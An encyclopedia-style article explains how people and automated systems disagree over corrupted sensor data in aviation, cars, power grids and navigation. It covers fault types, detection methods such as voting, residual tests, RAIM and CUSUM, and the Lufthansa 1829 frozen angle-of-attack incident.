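# Human–automation disagreement over data integrity in safety-critical decisions

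## What corrupted data are and how disagreement over them arises

Human–automation disagreement over data integrity occurs when a person and an automated system work from the same measurements, but only one treats them as corrupted. A pilot may disbelieve an airspeed that the flight computers continue to use. A laboratory program may block a blood result that looks plausible to the doctor who ordered it. The problem occurs wherever people rely on instruments to make decisions, including in cockpits, cars, hospitals, power-grid control rooms, drone operations and missile warning. It is awkward to resolve because people usually settle disagreements by looking at the data, which in this case are themselves in dispute.

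### Integrity, accuracy and availability

Data have integrity when they are what they are presented as, so that a user can act on them without being misled. Corrupted data describe the world incorrectly because of a fault, an error or deliberate falsification. Data are suspect when a person has reason to doubt them or a check has flagged them, but neither has shown them to be corrupted.

Computer security uses a narrower definition. Most of the definitions in the *data integrity* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, require only that nobody has altered the data without authority, and one also rules out accidental change, destruction or loss. A reading from a thermometer hanging in direct sunlight can meet all of these definitions and still be wrong. The *Data Integrity* entry in IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces a note from an industrial security standard saying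 that the term covers the constancy of data values, but not what the values represent or whether their source is trustworthy. A pilot relying on an airspeed reading is mostly concerned with its source. *Data Safety Guidance*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network, therefore uses a wider definition, under which data with integrity are "correct, true and unaltered".

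The same guidance lists accuracy (enough detail for the intended use) and availability (access when an authorised user demands it) as separate properties. For example, a bathroom scale that rounds to the nearest five kilograms is inaccurate, but its readings still have integrity. A scale with a dead battery is unavailable. A scale that shows 62.4 kilograms for a person who weighs 70 is available and detailed to the decimal, but its reading lacks integrity.

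Satellite navigation has separate numerical requirements for accuracy and integrity. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability as the four requirements that international standards place on such a system. According to *Integrity* (2011), an article in the online satellite navigation encyclopedia Navipedia, civil aviation usually measures accuracy at the 95th percentile, so 95% of errors must stay below a stated figure. Integrity requirements run from 99.999% to 99.9999999%, and therefore cover the rare large errors that the accuracy measure leaves out. Integrity also requires the system to give warnings. The alert limit is the largest error the system may have without issuing an alert, and the time to alert is the longest delay allowed between the system going out of tolerance and the alarm.

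A GNSS receiver in flight cannot determine its own error, so it computes a statistical bound on that error, called the protection level. The system counts as unavailable when the protection level exceeds the alert limit. Engineers reserve the term "hazardously misleading information" for the case in which the true error exceeds the alert limit but the system still counts as available. Shutting the system down whenever its accuracy was in doubt would prevent this, but would leave the crew with nothing to navigate by. The textbook chapter *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* treats this as a trade-off between integrity and both continuity and availability.

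### The forms corruption takes

Some sensors fail by shutting down, and others keep reporting but give wrong data. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart-home devices, calls these fail-stop and non-fail-stop faults. Disagreement comes from non-fail-stop faults, since a sensor that has shut down leaves little to argue about.

A *frozen value* is a reading that stays constant for longer than it should, like a fuel gauge stuck at half a tank. In the formula in *Tureis*, the reported value equals a constant *s* during the fault and the normal reading at all other times. People and programs overlook frozen values because the constant may lie inside the expected range, as half a tank does. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) mentions an aircraft example in which the vanes measuring the angle of attack (the angle between wing and airflow) stick in place.

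A *constant offset* is the kitchen scale that shows 50 grams with nothing on it. Calibration engineers write the relation as

reported value = β₀ + β₁ × true value,

where β₀ is the offset and β₁ the gain. A sound sensor has an offset of 0 and a gain of 1. *Slow drift*, the wall clock that loses a few seconds a day, means that β₀ or β₁ changes over time. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites a data sheet that bounds the gain drift of an electrochemical sensor at 5% a year. Spread evenly, that is about 0.014% a day, and no single day's reading would look odd to anyone.

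The terms for corrupted data vary between fields. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) defines drift as a constant offset throughout the data being examined. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes gradual drift from a consistent offset, and adds that the offset can remain from earlier drift. The two usages are similar in practice because a slow drift is nearly constant over a few minutes.

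A *spike* is a sudden large deviation, such as a runner's watch recording 60 kilometres an hour for one second. A cable that comes loose and reconnects at once can produce one. According to the Australian accident report quoted in Code7700's *bit flips*, one of the aircraft's air-data units transmitted many angle-of-attack spikes during a flight on 7 October 2008, and the flight control computers filtered out almost all of them. The same kind of failure in September 2006 had set off false stall warnings over 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path.

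The remaining forms can occur without a faulty sensor. *Stale data* were correct when recorded but no longer are. The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives the recorded positions of other aircraft as an example. A *mislabelled record* is a correct measurement attached to the wrong thing, as when two patients' blood tubes carry each other's labels. *Impact of a large-scale educational intervention program* cites mislabelling figures as high as 1 in 165 specimens. A similar error occurs when two patients with similar names end up sharing one set of records.

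A *falsified signal* is like a text message that displays a bank's name but comes from a thief. In navigation, spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. A forger can choose values that look right, unlike a stuck vane, which produces only the value at which it stuck. Digital signatures help against forgery, and Europe's Galileo satellites offer a way to authenticate their navigation messages. However, the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts that service to purposes with no impact on human life, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it.

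### Who can be wrong, and about what

Data are either sound or corrupted, a person either trusts or doubts them, and a machine either accepts or rejects them, which gives eight combinations. Many machines use a given input without checking it. This also counts as accepting it, because the effect on the outcome is the same.

| Data | Person | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Trusts | Accepts | Agreement, both right |
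| Sound | Trusts | Rejects | Disagreement: machine's false alarm |
| Sound | Doubts | Accepts | Disagreement: person's false alarm |
| Sound | Doubts | Rejects | Agreement, both wrong: shared false alarm |
| Corrupted | Trusts | Accepts | Agreement, both wrong: shared miss |
| Corrupted | Trusts | Rejects | Disagreement: person's miss |
| Corrupted | Doubts | Accepts | Disagreement: machine's miss |
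| Corrupted | Doubts | Rejects | Agreement, both right |

A false alarm means calling sound data corrupted, and a miss means accepting corrupted data as sound. In each of the four disagreements exactly one side is right, but nobody on the spot knows the data's true condition, which is given in the first column. When a pilot finds the airspeed believable and the computers reject it, either the computers are raising a false alarm or the pilot is committing a miss, and the pilot cannot tell which.

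The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If human judgement was too weak for the task, it is hard to say whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree. She called the monitor's job an "impossible task". Her argument is strongest where the computer weighs more variables, and faster, than a person can follow. It is weaker where the person has evidence that the computer lacks, such as the view through a window.

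Agreement between a person and a machine is weaker evidence than it seems. When both read the same frozen gauge, their agreement is one piece of evidence counted twice, and no alarm sounds. Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system itself is not working applies here. The person and the machine can also both reject good data, a shared false alarm that gets less attention but can be just as harmful. Even rejecting bad data can cause problems. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes a 2020 hazard study in which the system detected and rejected bad data as intended, but the team had not considered what would happen if it kept rejecting them for an extended period.

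### False alarms, misses and the base rate

Nearly every check has a detection threshold, the point at which a deviation is large enough to count as a sign of corruption. For example, a rule might flag two thermometers on the same wall when they differ by more than one degree. Tightening the rule to half a degree will catch more faults, but it will also flag more differences caused only by a passing cloud. Moving the threshold can reduce either misses or false alarms, but not both at once.

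The threshold also affects how early an alert comes. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that an earlier collision warning gives a driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary. Aviation researchers also test separately for unnecessary alarms. A research document from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, requires that designs meant to detect simultaneous faults in an aircraft's angle-of-attack, pressure and altitude sensors raise no alarm when there is no fault, and it proposes running these designs on recorded data from real flights.

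How far to believe an alarm depends on the base rate, meaning how often the data are corrupted, as well as on the accuracy of the check. Suppose that corruption affects 1 decision in 1,000, and that a check catches 99% of the corrupted cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound ones. Over a million decisions, the check would catch 990 of the 1,000 corrupted cases but also raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

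- Corrupted data lie behind 1,000 of them. The check catches 990 and misses 10.
- Sound data lie behind the other 999,000. The check raises a false alarm on 1% of these, which is 9,990.

That makes 10,980 alarms, of which 990 are true. As a formula,

share of alarms that are true = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

Only about 9% of the alarms are true. Catching every corrupted case would raise that to just 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. The base rate matters just as much. If 1 case in 165 were corrupted, the high figure for mislabelled blood tubes, about 38% of the original check's alarms would be true. If 1 in 10 were corrupted, as might happen under a sustained spoofing attack, about 92% would be true.

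Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about warnings to drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that are not coming. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that designers who insist on few misses add to these false alarms, and people may then stop heeding the alarm.

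An alarm that is right only 9% of the time is still informative, because it raises the probability of corruption ninetyfold from 0.1%. When the same check raises no alarm, the data are corrupt only about once in 99,000 times. These figures hold only while conditions stay as assumed. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes a data link between several safety-critical systems, with error checks designed to reject occasional faulty messages. A failed transmitter then filled the link with random noise. Some of the noise passed the checks by chance, and several apparently valid messages appeared every second, with potentially lethal effects.

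### The time budget

A crew could resolve nearly any of these disagreements in an afternoon by inspecting the sensor, calling the laboratory or comparing the reading with an independent one. But the time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when action still helps, is often much shorter than that.

Car engineers use a related quantity, the fault tolerant time interval. The international standard ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The interval starts at the fault, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If a hazard could follow ten seconds after a sensor fails and the check needs three seconds to raise an alarm, the driver has at most seven seconds to respond. The length of the interval is partly a guess because, according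 to the same paper, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

The time needed depends on the person. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies in which an automated car asks its driver to take over, concludes that the time budget must exceed the time the driver needs to regain control, but warns that drivers may mistake a request for a false alarm if it comes far too early. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes setting the budget at the predicted takeover time plus a limited buffer. If the driver in the example needs five of the seven seconds to take over, two remain for deciding whether the alarm is true, which is not enough for a comparison of instruments that takes four seconds.

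The sensor either has failed or has not, but a person or machine must act as if one of these were true before the answer can arrive. Waiting is also a choice, because the car or aircraft keeps moving on whichever assumption is already in force. A confirmation delay, the time a system waits for a doubtful reading to persist or be confirmed, uses up some of the time available to act. So does any dispute over final authority, the right to have one's judgement carried out when person and machine disagree. Haste may also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other evidence, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reviews studies with results in both directions.

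Besides time for the check itself, people need time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. Someone who has to step in without warning lacks that understanding and acts on minimum information. When a failure unfolds over minutes, practised responses can give the operator more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, with no role for manual rescue. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that they should not build the process.

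## How automated systems check their data

Every automated check compares a reading with something else, such as a fixed limit, another sensor, a model of the system or earlier readings. A check that uses more information can find subtler corruption but depends on more assumptions. The simplest checks need only one sensor and a few facts about the quantity it measures.

### Limits on a single sensor

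A range limit rejects values that cannot be true. A weather program might reject any outdoor temperature above 60 degrees Celsius. In a power grid, a voltage magnitude is the size of an oscillation, so it cannot be negative. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) gives a negative voltage magnitude as an example of a value that software can easily remove before it calculates anything else.

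A rate-of-change limit rejects changes that are too fast to be real. One way to write it is

|new reading − last accepted reading| ≤ fastest possible rate × time since the last accepted reading.

Suppose an aircraft's airspeed cannot change by more than 10 knots per second, and a program rejects readings that imply a faster change. If the last accepted value was 250 knots and the sensor reports 180 one second later, the program rejects the reading and keeps 250. If the next reading is 251, the program accepts it, and the false reading has no effect. But if the sensor stays at 180, the permitted change grows by 10 knots every second, and after seven seconds the program accepts the wrong value. A designer could stop the allowance from growing, but the program might then reject good readings indefinitely if the aircraft really slowed down during a gap in the data.

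Both limits depend on the designer knowing what is physically possible. They catch spikes and absurd values but miss frozen ones, so designers may add a rule that flags a sensor whose last digit has stopped changing. Slow drift passes all three rules.

The verdict is easy for an operator to understand because it concerns one sensor and has an obvious reason. But if the program fills the gap with the last good value and doesn't flag it, the operator sees an old reading that looks current.

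### Voting among three sensors

When three sensors measure the same thing, a program can sort the readings and use the middle one, without any rule about which values are plausible. If three airspeed sensors report 251, 249 and 180 knots, and the third is faulty, the program uses 249. The average would be about 227 knots, which is more than 20 knots too low.

Suppose a system takes the middle value of three sensor readings, and the two sound sensors read 249 and 251. If the faulty sensor reports 0, the middle value is 249, and if it reports 900, the middle value is 251. As long as two sensors are sound, the middle value is one of their readings or lies between them, whereas a single bad reading can shift an average by any amount.

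Voting often has a second stage, in which the program compares each sensor with the middle value and excludes any that differs by more than a threshold for longer than a set time. With a threshold of 20 knots, the sensor reading 180 would soon be excluded, leaving two. If those two later read 251 and 200, the program can detect that at least one is wrong but not which, and it may have to hand the decision to the crew.

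The method assumes that at most one sensor is corrupted at a time. If two sensors ice up together, they can outvote the working one. When only one is corrupted, the method handles spikes, frozen values and large offsets equally well, and it limits the damage from a drift too small to cross the threshold. The displayed airspeed stays plausible throughout, so the crew learn of the fault only if the designer has added a message about the excluded sensor.

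### The residual test

Installing three meters at every point of a power grid would be expensive. However, meters in different places measure flows that physical laws tie together, so each reading can be checked against the others. Engineers write the relation as

z = Hx + e.

- z is the list of m measurements.
- x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the system, called the state.
- H is a table of numbers, with m rows and n columns, that turns any state into the readings that perfect meters would give.
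- e is the list of measurement errors.

In a simple example, identical power lines join three stations, A, B and C, in a triangle. The state consists of two flows in megawatts, x₁ from A to B and x₂ from A to C. In a common simplified model, the flow on each line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends, so the flow from B to C is x₂ − x₁. The total leaving A is x₁ + x₂. Four meters measure the three line flows and this total, each with a typical error (standard deviation, σ) of 1 megawatt.

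The program first looks for the state that fits all the readings best. Weighted least squares, the usual method, picks the estimate x̂ that minimises

J = r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + … + rₘ²/σₘ²,

where r = z − Hx̂ is the list of residuals, the gaps between what the meters report and what the estimate implies. Dividing by σ² gives precise meters more weight than crude ones. For this small grid the solution is simple:

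x̂₁ = (z₁ − z₃ + z₄)/3 and x̂₂ = (z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/3.

The table shows one set of normal readings, and then the same set after the first meter has developed an offset of 9 megawatts.

| Meter | Model | Normal reading | Residual | Reading with fault | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A to B | x₁ | 41 | 1 | 50 | 7 | 8.6 |
| 2: A to C | x₂ | 69 | −1 | 69 | −1 | −1.2 |
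| 3: B to C | x₂ − x₁ | 31 | 1 | 31 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 4: Total leaving A | x₁ + x₂ | 110 | 0 | 110 | −3 | −5.2 |

With the normal readings, the estimates are 40 and 70 megawatts, and J = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. With the fault, the estimates become 43 and 70 megawatts, and J rises to 49 + 1 + 16 + 9 = 75.

To decide whether J is too large, the program uses the chi-square distribution, which describes how a sum of squared Gaussian errors varies by chance. The distribution has m − n degrees of freedom, the number of measurements beyond the minimum needed to find the state, which here is 4 − 2 = 2. The designer chooses a probability α and sets the threshold so that J would exceed it with that probability when the data are sound, as *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) explains. For α = 5%, the threshold is 5.99, so the normal readings pass and the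 faulty ones fail by a wide margin.

α is therefore the false-alarm rate of the test. A control centre that ran it once a minute at 5% would get about 72 false alarms a day. At 0.1% the threshold rises to 13.8 and the false alarms fall to one or two a day, but smaller faults then go undetected.

A large J shows that something is wrong, but not where. To find the meter, the program divides each residual by its own standard deviation, the square root of the matching diagonal entry of

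Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ,

where R is the table with each meter's σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Hᵀ is H with rows and columns exchanged. This correction matters because residuals are not equally free to vary. In the example their standard deviations are 0.82 for the first two meters and 0.58 for the others, although all four meters are equally precise. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses a limit of 3 and treats the meter with the largest normalised residual above it as the suspect. That is meter 1, at 8.6.

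Meters 3 and 4 are also above 3, although nothing is wrong with them, because the bad reading has pulled the estimate of x₁ from 40 to 43. The program should therefore remove only the worst reading and then run the whole estimate again, as in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020). Without meter 1, the estimate is 39.5 and 70, and J falls to 1.5. The data pass because this is below 3.84, the threshold for the one remaining degree of freedom. The same paper also allows the program to correct the reading by subtracting its estimated error. Here that error is 10.5, and 50 − 10.5 again gives 39.5.

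Removing the bad meter leaves three, whose normalised residuals are all the same size, 1.2. The test could still detect a second bad meter but could not identify which one it was, just as a voting program with two sensors can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong.

The test depends on a correct H, on known error sizes, and on errors that are Gaussian and independent of one another. It also assumes that bad measurements leave large residuals, but a forger who knows H can falsify readings without leaving them. Unlike voting, the test can catch a plausible but wrong value on a meter that has no duplicate, such as the 50-megawatt reading, which looks normal until the program compares it with the other three. According to *Modeling and performance evaluation of stealthy false data injection attacks* (2016), existing grid software raises an alarm when it finds bad data, removes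 them and recalculates until none remain. By the time an operator examines the alarm, the picture of the grid on the screen may already leave out the suspect meter.

This version of the test has no memory, since it uses only the latest set of readings. Drones and self-driving vehicles use another version that compares a new reading with a prediction from the recent past. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, describe how it works. Motion sensors in the vehicle measure acceleration and rotation many times a second, and software uses them to predict the next position. These predictions are good over short periods but drift over long ones. GPS readings arrive less often, but their errors do not build up. Whenever one arrives, the software computes

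test ratio = (GPS position − predicted position)² / (S × G²),

where S is the variance expected for that difference and G, the gate, is the number of standard deviations the designer will tolerate. A ratio above 1 marks the GPS reading as abnormal.

Suppose S is 4 square metres and G is 5. The permitted difference is then 10 metres, and a reading 12 metres from the prediction gives a ratio of 1.44, so the software flags it. If the vehicle has been without GPS for a while, the prediction is less certain and S may have grown to 16. The same 12-metre difference then gives a ratio of 0.36 and passes, so the software accepts a worse signal when its prediction is less certain.

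### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

A GPS receiver solves a problem of the same form as the grid's. The four unknowns are the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error, and each satellite provides one measurement. Four satellites are enough to calculate a position but not to check it, because some position and clock error will fit any four measurements exactly.

Receivers get around this by using extra satellites, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The FAA's *Navigation Aids*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's guidance for pilots, states that RAIM needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to also exclude the faulty satellite. A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in either case. As in the grid example, one spare measurement is enough to detect a fault and two are enough to locate it. Receivers have to do this themselves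 because GPS ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad satellite transmission.

RAIM gives pilots two kinds of message. One means that too few satellites are available to run the check, so the position may be correct but is unverified. The other means that the check ran and found an inconsistency. Both make the data suspect, but only the second is evidence of corruption.

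According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, on an advanced version of RAIM, the original method has been known in aviation since the late 1980s but supports only lateral navigation. Approaches that also need vertical guidance can use a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS). The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the European Union's space agency, EUSPA, describes how Europe's SBAS, EGNOS, operates. A network of ground stations receives GPS signals and uses them to detect faulty satellites and calculate corrections and integrity data. Geostationary satellites relay the results to aircraft. The aircraft's receiver then calculates its protection level, the bound on its own error (see the first section).

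A Gaussian error has about a one in ten million chance of being more than 5.33 standard deviations from the mean. If the receiver estimates the standard deviation of its vertical error at 5 metres, multiplying by 5.33 gives a vertical protection level of about 27 metres. This is below an alert limit of 35 metres, so the approach can go ahead. If poor satellite geometry raises the standard deviation to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres and the system counts as unavailable. The true error could be 2 metres in both cases, so the receiver will sometimes reject an accurate position.

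The true error can also exceed the protection level. If the protection level is 27 metres and the true error is 30, Navipedia calls the receiver's information misleading, but not hazardously misleading as long as the error is within the alert limit, here 35 metres. When a receiver relies on RAIM alone, the protection level depends on the satellites' positions and the errors engineers expect, not on the measurements. It can therefore be predicted, and pilots can check before departure whether RAIM will be available at their destination. If it will not be, the FAA tells them to use another navigation system, choose another route or destination, or wait.

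The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the international requirements for each type of operation. Those for a Category I precision approach, a descent towards the runway with both lateral and vertical guidance, are:

| Requirement | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (95%) | 16 m horizontal, 4 to 6 m vertical |
| Alert limit | 40 m horizontal, 10 to 35 m vertical |
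| Integrity | 1 − 2×10⁻⁷ in any approach |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Continuity | 1 − 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |

The permitted integrity risk is one in five million approaches. EUSPA defines this risk as the probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning within the time to alert. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, the six-second time to alert starts when the error passes the protection level. The pilot's reaction time is additional. An airliner descending at 140 knots on a three-degree path loses about 23 metres of height in six seconds. LPV-200, the EGNOS service for these approaches, supports decision heights as low as 200 feet (61 metres), so an aircraft at that height could lose more than a third of it before the warning appears.

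EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but not the continuity requirement. Even in the core of its coverage area, the stated risk of losing the service in any 15 seconds is just under 100 in a million, and the requirement is 8 in a million. International rules still allow authorities to publish approaches that use such a system, provided they manage the interruptions where necessary. An unexpected loss of guidance is inconvenient and sometimes risky, but the crew know about it, unlike an undetected error.

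The effect of exceeding the limit depends on how far the approach has progressed. A Garmin receiver manual reproduced by ManualsOnline describes a check 60 seconds before the final approach fix, the point where the final descent begins. If the receiver cannot meet the horizontal or vertical limit, it flags the glideslope indicator and displays "Approach downgraded - Use LNAV minima". The pilot may then continue with lateral guidance only, using the minimum altitudes for that kind of approach if any are published. Garmin's *Loss of SBAS*, a page about the company's cockpit displays, notes that the pilot may have to acknowledge a downgrade or abort the approach.

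The FAA's instructions for a RAIM warning are stricter. If the warning comes before the final approach waypoint, the pilot must not descend, and must instead fly on to the missed approach point and go around. If it comes after the waypoint, the pilot should climb and go around at once. The receiver may continue to show a position after the warning, but the pilot should treat it as advisory only. This can create a disagreement, because the aircraft symbol may still move smoothly along the expected track while the flag beside it indicates that the crew should not rely on it.

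Satellite integrity monitoring relies on the assumptions that the models behind its error bounds are right and that faults are rare. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) works best when one satellite's signal is inconsistent with the rest, so a consistent set of forged signals is harder to detect.

### Running sums for small, persistent shifts

A small sensor offset can last for hours without any single reading looking wrong. Suppose a test raises an alarm when a normalised residual exceeds 3, and a sensor develops an offset of one standard deviation. Each reading has only about a 2% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes 44 readings on average. Combining the readings would provide evidence of the offset much earlier, but the test checks each one without using those before it.

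The simplest remedy is to add up the residuals. Jung and Yoon use a plain running total as one of their criteria for detecting false GPS positions. Random errors partly cancel in the total, while a constant offset accumulates. But even a total of pure noise wanders further from zero the longer it runs, so a fixed threshold will eventually produce a false alarm.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, deals with this by subtracting a small allowance each time and never letting the sum fall below zero:

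Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + rₖ − κ), with an alarm when Cₖ > h.

Here rₖ is the k-th normalised residual, κ is the allowance and h is the threshold. Designers often set κ to half the shift they want to detect. A second sum with the signs reversed detects downward shifts. While the data are sound, the residuals average zero, and the allowance keeps bringing the sum back down.

A drifting sensor might produce the residuals 1.3, 0.6, 1.8, 0.2, 1.1, 1.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.7, none of which comes near 3. With κ = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum goes 0.8, 0.9, 2.2, 1.9, 2.5, 3.6, 4.0, 4.9, 5.1, and the alarm sounds at the ninth reading, when the sum first exceeds h. The alarm can also report the direction of the shift, given by its sign, and the last time the sum was zero, which is a reasonable estimate of when the trouble began. That estimate would help an operator decide which earlier readings to distrust.

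CUSUM relies on the residuals of a sound sensor averaging zero. If the model has a small bias, the sum will build up and the test will flag a sound sensor as faulty. If the threshold h is high, CUSUM is also slower than a single-reading test to detect large, sudden faults, so engineers often run both.

Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, use a variant in a drone that has to detect GPS spoofing. Their test value is the squared gap between the GPS reading and the prediction, scaled by its expected variance. The running sum multiplies its previous value by a forgetting factor δ, between 0 and 1, before adding the new one:

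Sₖ = δSₖ₋₁ + new test value, with an alarm when Sₖ > χ²/(1 − δ),

where χ² is the threshold that a single reading would have to pass.

With δ = 0.9 and two position coordinates, a 5% single-reading threshold of 5.99 gives an alarm level of 59.9. In normal flight the test value averages 2, and the sum stays near 20. A single value of 40, though far above 5.99, raises the sum only to 58 and causes no alarm. A forged signal that held the value at 7 would set off the alarm after 16 readings, but one that held it at 5 would never do so, because the sum would level off at 50. This variant is therefore good at avoiding alarms from brief noise, but unlike the classical test it does not accumulate evidence of shifts that stay below the single-reading threshold.

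The verdict in this design goes straight to the drone's control software. When the alarm goes off, the software stops using GPS for control, navigates by motion sensors and steers out of the spoofer's range. It keeps comparing the GPS signal with its predictions and returns to normal control when the sum falls below the alarm level. The drone cannot do without GPS for long, because its position becomes more uncertain the longer it relies on motion sensors alone.

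### Learned anomaly detectors

In all the checks so far, an engineer specifies what normal data look like. A learned detector learns this from recorded data. One common type, the autoencoder, compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals from them. Because it is trained on normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The difference between the original and rebuilt readings serves as the residual. Another type, the classifier, is trained on labelled examples of sound and corrupted data and can identify the kind of fault if it resembles one in the examples.

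The 2020 survey that mentions negative voltages covers learned detectors for power grids, and *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification* combines machine learning with the state estimation described above. For GPS spoofing, Jung and Yoon report in their 2025 paper that many groups are now studying detectors that use artificial intelligence, but that these still rely on differences from estimated values. If so, learning can improve the prediction or the way a program judges the differences, but when a false signal stays close to the estimate, a learned detector has little more information to use than a simple test ratio does.

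Learned detectors are mainly attractive for systems too complicated for anyone to write down equations relating the measurements. A pump's pressure, flow and temperature may each be within limits even though the combination never occurs in a healthy pump. A learned detector can recognize this without a formula for the pump.

The main assumption in anomaly detection is that new data will resemble the training data. A designer might set the alarm threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 normal records exceeds it. That false-alarm rate holds while conditions stay the same, but a heatwave or a new type of pump can produce readings that are accurate but unfamiliar. The detector would flag these too, because it measures how unusual the data are, not whether they are wrong.

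An anomaly detector usually outputs a score, sometimes with a list of the inputs that contributed most. An operator can check a message such as "airspeed sensor 3 differs from the other two by 70 knots" against the instruments. A score of 0.93 is harder to check, so the operator may only be able to accept or ignore it.

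## Why automated checks accept corrupted data

Every check in the previous section compares a reading with something else. Corrupted data can get through when the other sensors share the fault, when the false values agree with the model, when the corruption arises after the comparison, or when, as in some systems, there is no comparison.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting among three sensors protects against one bad sensor. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, froze at almost the same angle. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight.

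The aircraft left Bilbao for Munich at 07:48 in the rain, with 109 people on board and the co-pilot flying. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through 19,500 feet in air at −35 °C, sensor 1 stopped moving. Sensor 2 stopped about a minute after that. The flight recorder shows constant angles of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, while Airbus's analysis gives 4.5 degrees for both. This had no effect at first, because a frozen vane keeps reporting the angle that was correct when it froze. Two vanes that freeze at about the same time will therefore give similar readings, which remain accurate for a while.

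The A321's two elevator aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll, receive angle-of-attack readings from three sensors, each through its own air data reference unit (ADR). They compare each reading with the average of all three and reject an ADR whose value is too far from it. As long as ADRs 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers use only those two in their calculations.

Suppose the two frozen sensors report 4.5 degrees and the true angle has fallen to 1.5. The average of the three readings is then 3.5. The working sensor is 2 degrees away from the average, and the frozen ones are only 1 degree away. Whatever the true angle is, the working sensor will be twice as far from the average as the two that agree, so it will reach the threshold first.

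The computers use the angle of attack to prevent a stall. When the angle reaches a limit called AlphaProt, they lower the nose. This limit falls as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, rises. Near 31,000 feet, the commander noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed display was growing unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the climb rate from about 800 to 500 feet per minute so that the aircraft could accelerate. Accelerating normally increases the margin above a stall, because a faster aircraft needs a smaller angle of attack. But the measured angle was frozen, so accelerating lowered the limit without lowering the measured angle.

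At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. AlphaProt was then 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the angle the computers had calculated. With the autopilot on, the protection activates only when the angle is one degree above the limit, but in manual flight it activates at the limit, so it became active at once. The nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back up to three-quarters of its travel. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, the co-pilot said that the aircraft was barely responding, and the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. By 08:05:20 the aircraft was level at about 27,000 feet, but the commander had to keep the stick about two-thirds back to hold it there.

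The frozen reading also explains why the pilots had to pull so hard. When the protection is active, the stick position selects an angle of attack, from AlphaProt with the stick released to a higher limit, AlphaMax, with the stick fully back. The computers move the elevators until the measured angle matches the selected one. Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle until the two match, and the computers stop. A frozen sensor doesn't register the reduction, so the computers continue until the pilot selects an angle at least as high as the frozen one. At Mach 0.675, AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees, above the frozen reading of 4.5, so the pilots could still select a high enough angle. At a higher Mach number, AlphaMax could fall below the frozen reading, and then even full back stick might not stop the descent. Airbus warned airlines of this possibility a month later.

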